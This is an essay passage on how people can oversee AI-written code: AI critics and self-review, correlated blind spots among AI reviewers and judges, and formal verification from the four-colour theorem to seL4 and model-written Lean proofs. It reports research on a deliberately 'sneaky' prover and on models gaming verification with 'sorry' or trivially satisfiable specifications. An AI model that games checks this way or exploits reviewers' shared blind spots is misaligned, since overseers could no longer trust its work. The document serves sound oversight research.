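Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* cites another Anthropic study, which found that setting up, directing and supervising AI grew from 10% of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. Agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for human input, perhaps because people are examining the work carefully, or perhaps only because each person is handling too many agents. Anthropic quotes one employee who describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have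 no idea what I've been up to anymore."

Google says that engineers approve its AI-generated code, but approval can mean anything from careful study to a glance. Other companies are also using models to review code. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells automated review. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

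### Using models to help people judge

Finding a fault is usually harder than checking one that somebody has pointed out. A reviewer with 500 lines to read doesn't know where the fault is or what kind to look for. If a model reports that the change to the online shop adds a delivery charge to some discounted orders, the reviewer can test that by running one such order. Specific claims like this could help people judge code they could not judge alone. Researchers call the general idea scalable oversight, because they hope it will keep working as models' output outgrows what people can assess unaided.

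Two OpenAI experiments from 2024 are early examples. Their numbers are mainly of historical interest because the models were much weaker than today's, but laboratories still face the difficulties OpenAI encountered.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To produce code with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it in a review. Contractors then ranked several critiques of the same code. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings and used its predictions as the reward for training CriticGPT.

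Contractors preferred the critic model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with errors that ChatGPT had made itself. The critic also caught more bugs than people OpenAI paid to review the code. But it sometimes reported problems that did not exist, which could lead a person to change code that was already correct. A person working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. OpenAI reported that contractors preferred these joint critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

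This is good evidence that a critic can help with an easy kind of fault. The answers were short, and most errors were each confined to one place, so the results may not extend to delocalized defects in a large program. Reviewers can also make errors of omission when a critic flags nothing, as the students in the flight simulator did when their aid gave no alert.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make the work itself easier to check. They had noticed that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when judging these heavily optimised solutions as when judging less optimised ones. The researchers used grade-school maths problems with known answers. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much weaker one, the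 verifier, estimated whether they were correct. The training went as follows:

1. The prover wrote solutions in two roles. In the helpful role it tried to solve the problem correctly, and in the "sneaky" role it tried to write a convincing solution with a wrong answer.
2. The researchers trained the verifier on these solutions, using the known answers to show it which were correct.
3. They trained the prover with the verifier's scores. The helpful role earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that it found convincing.
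4. They trained a new verifier on the solutions collected so far, including the latest deceptive ones, and repeated the process.

The sneaky role is meant to stop the prover from learning a style that the verifier accepts whether or not the answer is right. As training continued, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful solutions became more accurate. Although the researchers had trained the prover only to satisfy a small model, people under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful solutions. They became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky ones.

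The helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers. If ordinary training would raise the share of problems solved from 60% to 80%, the easily checked version would reach about 70%. A laboratory might accept that for a safety-critical component, but competition makes it harder to accept for a main product. The method also needs problems with known correct answers, which exist for grade-school maths but not for writing programs to monitor a new kind of agent.

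### What agents catch and misunderstand

By 2026 model-written reviews were common enough for researchers to study how developers respond to them. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) analysed 54,713 comments that Copilot, Cursor and Codex left on pull requests in 341 popular Python projects. Project members marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved on GitHub, compared with 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's.

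These rates suggest that developers find many of the comments worth acting on, but don't measure accuracy. A developer can mark a comment as resolved to clear it from the screen, or accept a bad suggestion without checking it. About 76% of comments that included a ready-made code change proved useful by the researchers' measure, compared with 65% of the others, perhaps partly because developers can accept these changes with one click. Cynthia and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Goldman and others in which 60% to 70% of model-written comments stayed unresolved, so the rate varies widely with the setting.

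Most unresolved comments received no reply, but the researchers read 470 discussions in which developers explained their responses. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 67, the agent was wrong, as when one warned about a problem that the code already handled four lines above.

In another 112 discussions, the code had been written that way on purpose. One agent suggested that a program handle a missing value, but the developers had agreed that they preferred an error. Nearly three quarters of these replies came from the projects' most active contributors, who made up 60% of the sample. In Naur's terms, the agents had the program text but lacked part of the theory.

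The study doesn't cover the faults the agents failed to mention, which matter more if nobody else will read the code. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026) offer some indirect evidence in *Code Understanding Is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*. They generated 6,840 programming tasks of different sizes, such as passing a new value through a chain of functions or deleting unused functions. Models without tools did worse as the tasks grew, while agents with tools stayed nearly perfect on most tasks. The agents often avoided the hard part by writing a small script to search or change the code.

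The researchers then designed a task that was difficult to hand over to a script. Each agent received two classes, or blocks of related code, that did the same calculations except in a few places. It had to move everything they had in common into a shared class and leave only the differences. The researchers disguised the similarities by renaming variables, reordering lines and rewriting the arithmetic, much as in this example:

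```
# Class A
fee = 3 * weight
total = fee + base

# Class B
p = weight + weight + weight
q = base + p
```

Both versions compute the same total. Changing the last plus sign to a minus would make the totals differ, but a search for matching text would not show whether the two versions were equivalent. The agents' accuracy fell sharply as the classes grew from 5 lines to 200, and it also fell as the researchers increased the number of real differences from one to three to five.

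More than 90% of the agents' solutions still behaved correctly. The agents usually failed because they didn't notice that some pieces of code were equivalent, so they left too much code separate. They did better when the variables kept their original names, which suggests that they partly relied on names to judge what code did. People also rely on names, as the programmers who misread IREC did. A misleading name might therefore fool both an agent and the person checking its work.

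The editing experiment by Balepur and colleagues tested the ability to decide whether new code does the same thing as old code. Agents that review code often need this ability too, although they don't have to merge two classes. They may review most reliably when they can turn a suspicion into something a tool can check, such as a search or a failing test.

### Errors that reviewers share

A laboratory can have several agents review each change, but how much this helps depends on whether they miss the same defects. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, 10% of 10%, or 1%, of defects get past both. If they miss exactly the same defects, 10% get past both, and the second reviewer adds nothing. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, more than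 five times the share for independent reviewers.

Reviewers can miss the same defects even if they never communicate and learned from different material, because some defects are hard for everyone to find. In a hypothetical case, each reviewer might miss 10% of all defects, most of them hard ones.

| Type of defect | Share of all defects | Missed by each reviewer | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
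| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| All | 100% | 10% | 6.8% |

Within each row the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but together they miss nearly seven times as many defects as the simple calculation predicts. Software engineers encountered this problem long before AI agents existed. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program. They ran each version on a million inputs, and different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

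Models are also likely to agree because they learn from much of the same public code and text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when different companies had built them. Using a competitor's model as the second reviewer should therefore help somewhat, but less than it would if the models' errors were independent. These results come from quiz questions and older models, so the overlap in code review could be higher or lower.

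A model may also overrate work that resembles its own. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to theirs. Anthropic checked for this bias in a study where Claude judged whether a model or a human researcher had proposed the better next step. The judge preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time in cases chosen because the human had gone wrong, but preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time where the human had chosen well. The judge evidently didn't favour models regardless of merit, though it could still miss the same errors they do.

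Clinton claims that Anthropic's specialised reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots", but he does not report measuring how much their blindspots overlap. Narrow assignments prevent one kind of shared error, because an agent that only looks for security flaws won't neglect them to comment on style. But if the agents run on the same model, they share its gaps in knowledge. In the Bun port, for example, the model reviewers all missed the 19 known regressions.

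Anthropic has some evidence on whether models miss the same bugs as people. It went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review would have caught roughly a third of them. Those bugs had already got past the checks the company used at the time, so they are a harder test than a random selection of defects. If ordinary checks let 10% of defects through and the model caught a third of those, about 6.7% would remain. This is a worthwhile improvement, but far from the 1% that would remain after two independent checks that each missed 10%. The bugs that cause incidents may also differ from the many that get through without much effect.

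Shared errors are hard to detect because the more two reviewers' blind spots overlap, the more their findings agree and the safer the code seems. Suppose a program has 100 defects and two reviewers each find 90. If they work independently, 81 of their findings should be the same. A formula that ecologists use to estimate animal populations then puts the total number of defects at 90 × 90 ÷ 81, or 100. If both reviewers find the same 90, the formula gives 90 × 90 ÷ 90, or 90, and the code appears to have no defects left to find, although both reviewers missed the same 10.

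Planting known defects avoids this, because the testers know what the reviewers should have found. Clinton's team does something similar when it tries to get malicious changes past new review agents, which at first can only post comments for a person to approve. To measure overlap, the testers would also have to record which planted defects each agent missed and whether the other agents caught them. The result would depend on planting realistic defects, including some spread across several files.

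Adding reviewers cannot make up for information that none of them has. Ten agents could read a script that counts unsafe answers and all accept it, because nothing in the code shows how its author meant to treat unfinished answers. The researcher who designed the evaluation could quickly settle the question, but someone would have to think to ask.

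## Formal proof as a substitute for reading the code

A reviewer can overlook a fault because it is hard to see, or because the reviewer has the same blind spot as the model that wrote the code. Formal verification avoids this problem with a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program meets its specification, which states what the program must do. People then read the specification instead of the code. Mathematicians began arguing about a similar reliance on computers in the 1970s, when two of them used a computer to prove a theorem and nobody could check the computer's work by hand.

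### The four-colour theorem

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They trace the problem to a letter that Francis Guthrie wrote to his brother in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, but no one noticed for ten years that it was wrong.

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They assumed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They drew up a list of arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They then showed that it cannot contain any, because each arrangement is "reducible", meaning that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if a certain smaller map can.

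A region with three neighbours is a simple example. If it merges with one of them, the map has one region fewer, so four colours are enough. When the region becomes separate again, its three neighbours use at most three colours, which leaves one for it. Kempe thought four simple cases like this would complete the proof, but his argument failed for a region with five neighbours. Appel and Haken needed more than a thousand arrangements, which they checked by computer.

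Other mathematicians published a simpler version in 1995 with 633 arrangements. Georges Gonthier writes in *Formal Proof* (2008) that 137 of these were of the largest size, with about 20 million cases each. A person checking one case per second without stopping would need about 87 years for those alone. Readers could follow the written part of the argument, but they could not check the code by reading it. Running the program again helped little, because a programming mistake would give the same wrong answer each time.

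Appel recalled that in an early audience, people over 40 could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while people under 40 could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculations was. He later suggested that anyone still worried could write their own checking program. That would catch a mistake in one program, but Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

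### Whether a proof nobody can read is a proof

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer had changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

1. A traditional proof is convincing, mathematicians can survey it, and they can write it out in formal logic.
2. Nobody can survey the four-colour proof, because checking its calculations would take more than a lifetime.
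3. Mathematicians therefore have to trust a computer, and their reasons for trusting it are empirical, like a scientist's reasons for trusting an instrument.
4. The four-colour theorem is thus the first that people know partly by experiment, and it is open to the kind of error that experiments are.

Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with checking it. He argued that a good mathematician's complicated proof is still a proof in the same sense when someone else cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker accepted that relying on a computer is partly empirical, but thought the same was true of calculations by hand. Swart (1980) argued that all mathematical truths are a priori however people arrive at them, and proposed a new category between a conjecture and a theorem. Dag Prawitz later agreed with Tymoczko that people know the theorem only a posteriori, but added that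 a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

Kempe's mistake supports Detlefsen and Luker, since his proof was short enough to read and still misled people for a decade. But their reply does not make the 1976 program easier to check. Secco and Pereira divide what Tymoczko called surveying into checking every step and understanding why the steps are sufficient. Mathematicians understood why a complete list of reducible arrangements would settle the four-colour question, but they had to trust that the program had tested the arrangements correctly.

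Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, removed most of the need for that trust. In 2000 he set out to prove that part of the 1995 code was correct. He succeeded, but then had to ask whether he had proved the right statement about the code. The only way he saw to settle this was to put the entire theorem into a form that a machine could check, which he finished doing in 2005.

He wrote a program that tests whether an arrangement is reducible, and proved once that whenever it returns "true", the arrangement is reducible. The machine could then run the program on each of the 633 arrangements and accept the results as part of the proof, so he did not have to write out millions of cases.

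A sceptic no longer has to follow the proof, but still has to read the definitions to be sure that the theorem means what its name suggests. Gonthier's first version relied on about 5,000 lines of specialised definitions. He then proved a version that needs only about 40 lines of definitions on the geometry of maps and 100 on the real numbers. The whole proof is about 60,000 lines, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, so a sceptic has to read about a quarter of 1% of it.

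### How a proof assistant works

Gonthier used Coq, a proof assistant. Harrison (2008) defines a formal proof as one written in a precise artificial language that allows only a fixed set of steps, so that checking it is purely mechanical. A proof assistant does this checking and can also help people construct the proof.

A small part of the proof assistant, called the kernel, checks each step of a proof. For example, if a proof has established that every one-item list is in order and that a particular list has one item, a kernel rule allows the conclusion that this list is in order. The kernel rejects any step that its rules do not allow, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a search program or an AI model wrote the proof. A fault elsewhere in the proof assistant may waste time, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid proof.

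Designers keep a proof assistant's kernel short so that people can check it. The kernel of HOL Light has fewer than 500 lines, according to the teaching handout *How to Trust A Mathematical Proof*. A person needs to read the kernel carefully only once, however many proofs it checks, whereas a code reviewer has to start again with each change.

| Part | What it contains | What a person still has to do |
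|---|---|---|
| Specification | What the program must do | Read it with all its definitions, and judge whether it is what users want |
| Program | The instructions that run | Examine it for anything the specification leaves out, such as speed |
| Proof | The steps that connect the program to the specification | Make sure it has no gaps or extra axioms, which the software can list |
| Kernel | The rules for a valid step | Trust it, or read it once |
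| Assumptions | What the proof takes for granted, such as working hardware | Check that they hold where the program will run |

### A specification for sorting

A sorting program takes a list of numbers and puts them in order. Here is a specification and a program in Dafny, a language designed for verification:

```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j ::
    0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
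{
  output := [];
}
```

The condition after `ensures` requires that no number in the output be larger than a later one. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order, so the program meets the specification, and the proof that it does is valid.

The specification needs a second condition:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
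```

A multiset records how many times each item occurs in a list. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output must now contain one 1 and two 3s. The empty list contains neither, so Dafny rejects the program. If the condition ignored repeats, a program could drop one of the 3s and return 1, 3.

With both conditions, only one output is possible for each input. Any two ordered lists with the same items must begin with the same smallest number. The same reasoning applies to what is left after removing that number from both, so the lists are identical. A program that always returns the same list, such as an empty one, can therefore no longer pass.

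The specification still does not cover everything a user might want, such as speed. A program that tried every possible order until it found the right one would satisfy both conditions, but a list of 20 different numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years.

### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel, which is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the part with unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program on the machine. In 2009 a group in Sydney completed a proof that a small kernel called seL4 does what its specification requires. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) wrote that they believed this was the first such proof for a complete, general-purpose operating-system kernel.

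| Item | Size or effort |
|---|---|
| C code | 8,700 lines, of which 7,500 are verified |
| Assembly code | 600 lines, unverified |
| Main specification | 4,900 lines |
| Proof | 200,000 lines |
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 person-years |
| Proof, including new tools and research | About 20 person-years |

At the 520 lines an hour that Baum and colleagues measured, one person could read the C code in about 17 hours. The group that wrote the proof spent 20 person-years on it because reading is unreliable, even when a program is short enough to read.

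The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The main specification describes the effect of each request a program can make. A more detailed one, which a tool translated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code. The group proved that the detailed specification behaves only as the main one allows, and then that the C code behaves only as the detailed one allows. The verified code therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop, as long as the assumptions hold.

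Most of the work in the first of these steps concerned invariants, which are conditions that must hold before and after every operation. One of seL4's invariants is that if one object refers to another, there is always a way back from the second to the first. The code that deletes objects relies on this to find and remove every remaining reference. A change in a distant part of the code could break the invariant, and a reviewer who looked only at the changed lines would probably miss the problem. The proof makes this dependence explicit, and the proof assistant rejects any operation that breaks the invariant.

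Testing and student projects had found 16 defects in the C code before the group began verifying it in earnest. The verification found another 144. Many were simple. For example, the interrupt controller returns 0xFF when there is no interrupt, but one line of code checked for zero.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite continuous testing and more than a decade of use. The developers have a stake in this result, but they also report finding small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel over the same period, which suggests that they were looking for defects. They also cite outside researchers who used six years of processor time to test CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. Its middle stages had none of the bugs that the researchers found in every other compiler they tested.

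### What the seL4 proof assumes

The 2009 proof covers only what its authors modelled. It assumes that the compiler, the assembly code, the boot code and the hardware are correct. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes a later proof that the machine instructions match the C code, so on some processors users no longer have to trust the compiler.

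seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the remaining assumptions. One is that devices able to write to memory without going through the processor will not overwrite the kernel, as a faulty one could. Another is that the hardware stays within its operating conditions. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing, so a program might still obtain some secret information from how long an operation takes. The developers argue that a short, explicit list is far easier to examine than thousands of lines of code. That seems right, although checking each item requires knowledge that the proof does not supply. For example, someone who installs a new network card has to find out whether it can write to memory directly.

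Changing the code can also require a lot of work on the proof. The group spent a day writing a simple system call that combined existing ones, and less than a week's work adjusting the proof. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke several invariants, and repairing the proof took about a person-year, or 17% of the original effort.

### Whether the specification is easier to understand

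Klein and colleagues note that a cynic might say the proof only shows that the program has the same bugs as its specification. They reply that the specification is shorter and uses simpler concepts. In the same notation, the specification takes 4,900 lines and the C code takes 15,000.

That is a saving, but 4,900 lines are still far more than anyone can hold in mind. The group also had to revise the specifications, making about 300 changes to the main one and 200 to the detailed one during the first step of the proof. About half of these changes related to bugs in the design or algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. The proof exposed mistakes that made the two descriptions disagree or broke an invariant, but it would not have exposed a misunderstanding of users' needs that both descriptions shared. The developers therefore still test verified code to confirm that it behaves as they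 intended.

If Bun had a specification a third as long as its million lines of Rust, one person would need about 16 working weeks to read it. That would be far less time than reading the code takes, but still too long for a quick check.

How much shorter a specification is than its program depends on what the program does. A specification for sorting needs only two conditions, however elaborate the program is. But for the function in the online shop that subtracts a discount from a total, the natural specification is that the result equals the total minus the discount, which restates the program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, note that some existing specifications repeat the algorithm. Formal proof saves the most reading when the desired result is simple to describe but complicated to achieve. It saves less for much business software, where simple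 code records thousands of separate decisions.

A short specification can still be useful for such software. When the agent changed how the shop stored order totals, the developer could have asked for a proof that every order would cost the customer the same as before. The attempt would have failed on a $55 order with a $10 discount and exposed the new delivery charge, even though nobody had written down a rule about discounts. The old program would have served as the specification, as in the Bun rewrite. This works only when the behaviour is supposed to stay the same.

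Some requirements have no known formal statement. A laboratory could prove that its evaluation script divides the number of answers marked unsafe by the number of finished answers, but not that the marked answers are the dangerous ones, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a dangerous answer. *Intent Formalization* (2026) calls turning what people want into specifications a "grand challenge" in its title.

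### How well models write verified programs

Few companies verify their software because proofs like seL4's are expensive to write. If models could write the proofs, the main expense would disappear. Bursuc and colleagues use the term "vericoding" for a task in which a model receives a formal specification and has to produce both a program and a proof that the program meets it. They collected 12,504 specifications and tested models on the 10,868 that passed their quality checks.

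The models usually had five attempts at each task and saw the error messages after each failure. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, a proof assistant. Dafny and Verus fill in many steps automatically, while Lean needs a more explicit proof. The three sets of tasks also differed, so the gap isn't due to the languages alone. Most tasks involved a single function, which is far smaller than an operating-system kernel.

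These results are already old, and progress had been fast. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

The task is harder when the model must also write the specification. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites results for o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 189 tasks in Lean. o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of them and correct specifications for 52.3%, but completed the proof for only 4.9%. The specification figure is more worrying because a wrong specification can pass every check, whereas a failed proof is obvious and better models can make up for it by trying again.

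By 2026 researchers were testing agents that could run the proof checker themselves. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) evaluates three of them, including Claude Code with Opus 4.6, on Lean tasks that require both writing a program and verifying it. It concludes that the usual scoring method misses some of what the agents can do, and warns that success in proving mathematical theorems may not carry over to programs. *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build entire verified codebases.

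Models also find ways to pass verification without doing the work. Lean has a keyword, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and Dafny has similar ways to skip a check. Before accepting a model's answer, Bursuc and colleagues had to search it for such tricks. They also found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, much like the empty list in the sorting example. In some, a model had dropped a condition while translating the specification from another language, and in others the human author had left something out. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes a newer system that rejects programs with missing or trivially true conditions and has a model look for other forms of cheating.

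These checks would catch a specification that required nothing, but they might miss the first sorting specification, because it does require something. A person can protect against this by writing the specification, or at least reading it closely, and by preventing the model from changing it. It also helps to run the program on a few examples with known answers, and in this case the list 3, 1, 3 would have been enough to reveal the problem.

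### Proofs that nobody has read

In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced results on ten long-standing open problems. According to the company's description, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Finding all the solutions took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's public prices for an earlier model.

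On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, which address 372 open problems, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026). Many came with Lean proofs. OpenAI warned that the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, The Next Web reports. *Calabi-Yau at 50* describes trust in mathematics as "migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler".

For the manuscripts with a Lean proof, the kernel can confirm that the formal statement follows from its definitions and axioms. An expert still has to confirm that the statement matches the result claimed in the manuscript. A slightly wrong definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one, just as leaving out a condition made sorting trivial. The explanation in the manuscript might also differ from the formal proof. The kernel does not check whether a result is new, whether the manuscript credits earlier work, or whether the result is worth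 knowing. Reading 722 statements is much less work than refereeing 722 papers, but each statement needs a reader who knows the subject.

The mathematician Terence Tao discussed this situation before the October release, in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026). In his account, mathematicians who solve a problem want a correct proof, but they also want a clear explanation, other mathematicians who absorb and use the ideas, and eventually a place for the result in the textbooks. These used to come together, because anyone who found a proof normally understood it and could explain it. A model can now produce a verified proof that not even the person who asked for it understands.

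Tao points to a database of problems posed by Paul Erdős that already contained dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert had volunteered to vouch for a substantial number of them, and some submitters said they were not qualified to do so themselves. He expects proofs to accumulate faster than people can absorb them, and proposes that nobody should publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof unfinished until somebody can explain it properly, even when a machine has confirmed every step.

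Better writing by models may not solve this. Tao finds that their proofs often dwell on trivial steps and hurry through the new ideas. Very smooth text can also make every step look equally easy, whereas an author who struggled usually leaves signs of where readers should slow down, such as an unusually careful lemma. People may also miss insights when a model does the formalising. Having to state every step led Gonthier to what he believed was a new definition of a planar map, and he thought this kind of insight might be the most promising aspect of formal proof.

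Tao's rule would be too strict for most software. Mathematicians want to know why a theorem is true, while someone who runs seL4 mainly wants it to work, which it does whether or not they can explain the proof. But people who change a verified program are more like the mathematicians, because they need to understand the proof. When the seL4 group added the feature that took a person-year, they had to work out which invariants no longer held and what should replace them. A model might now repair such a proof much faster, but it might do so by weakening an invariant that people planned to rely on, even though the specification does not require it. Only someone who knew the invariant's purpose would object.
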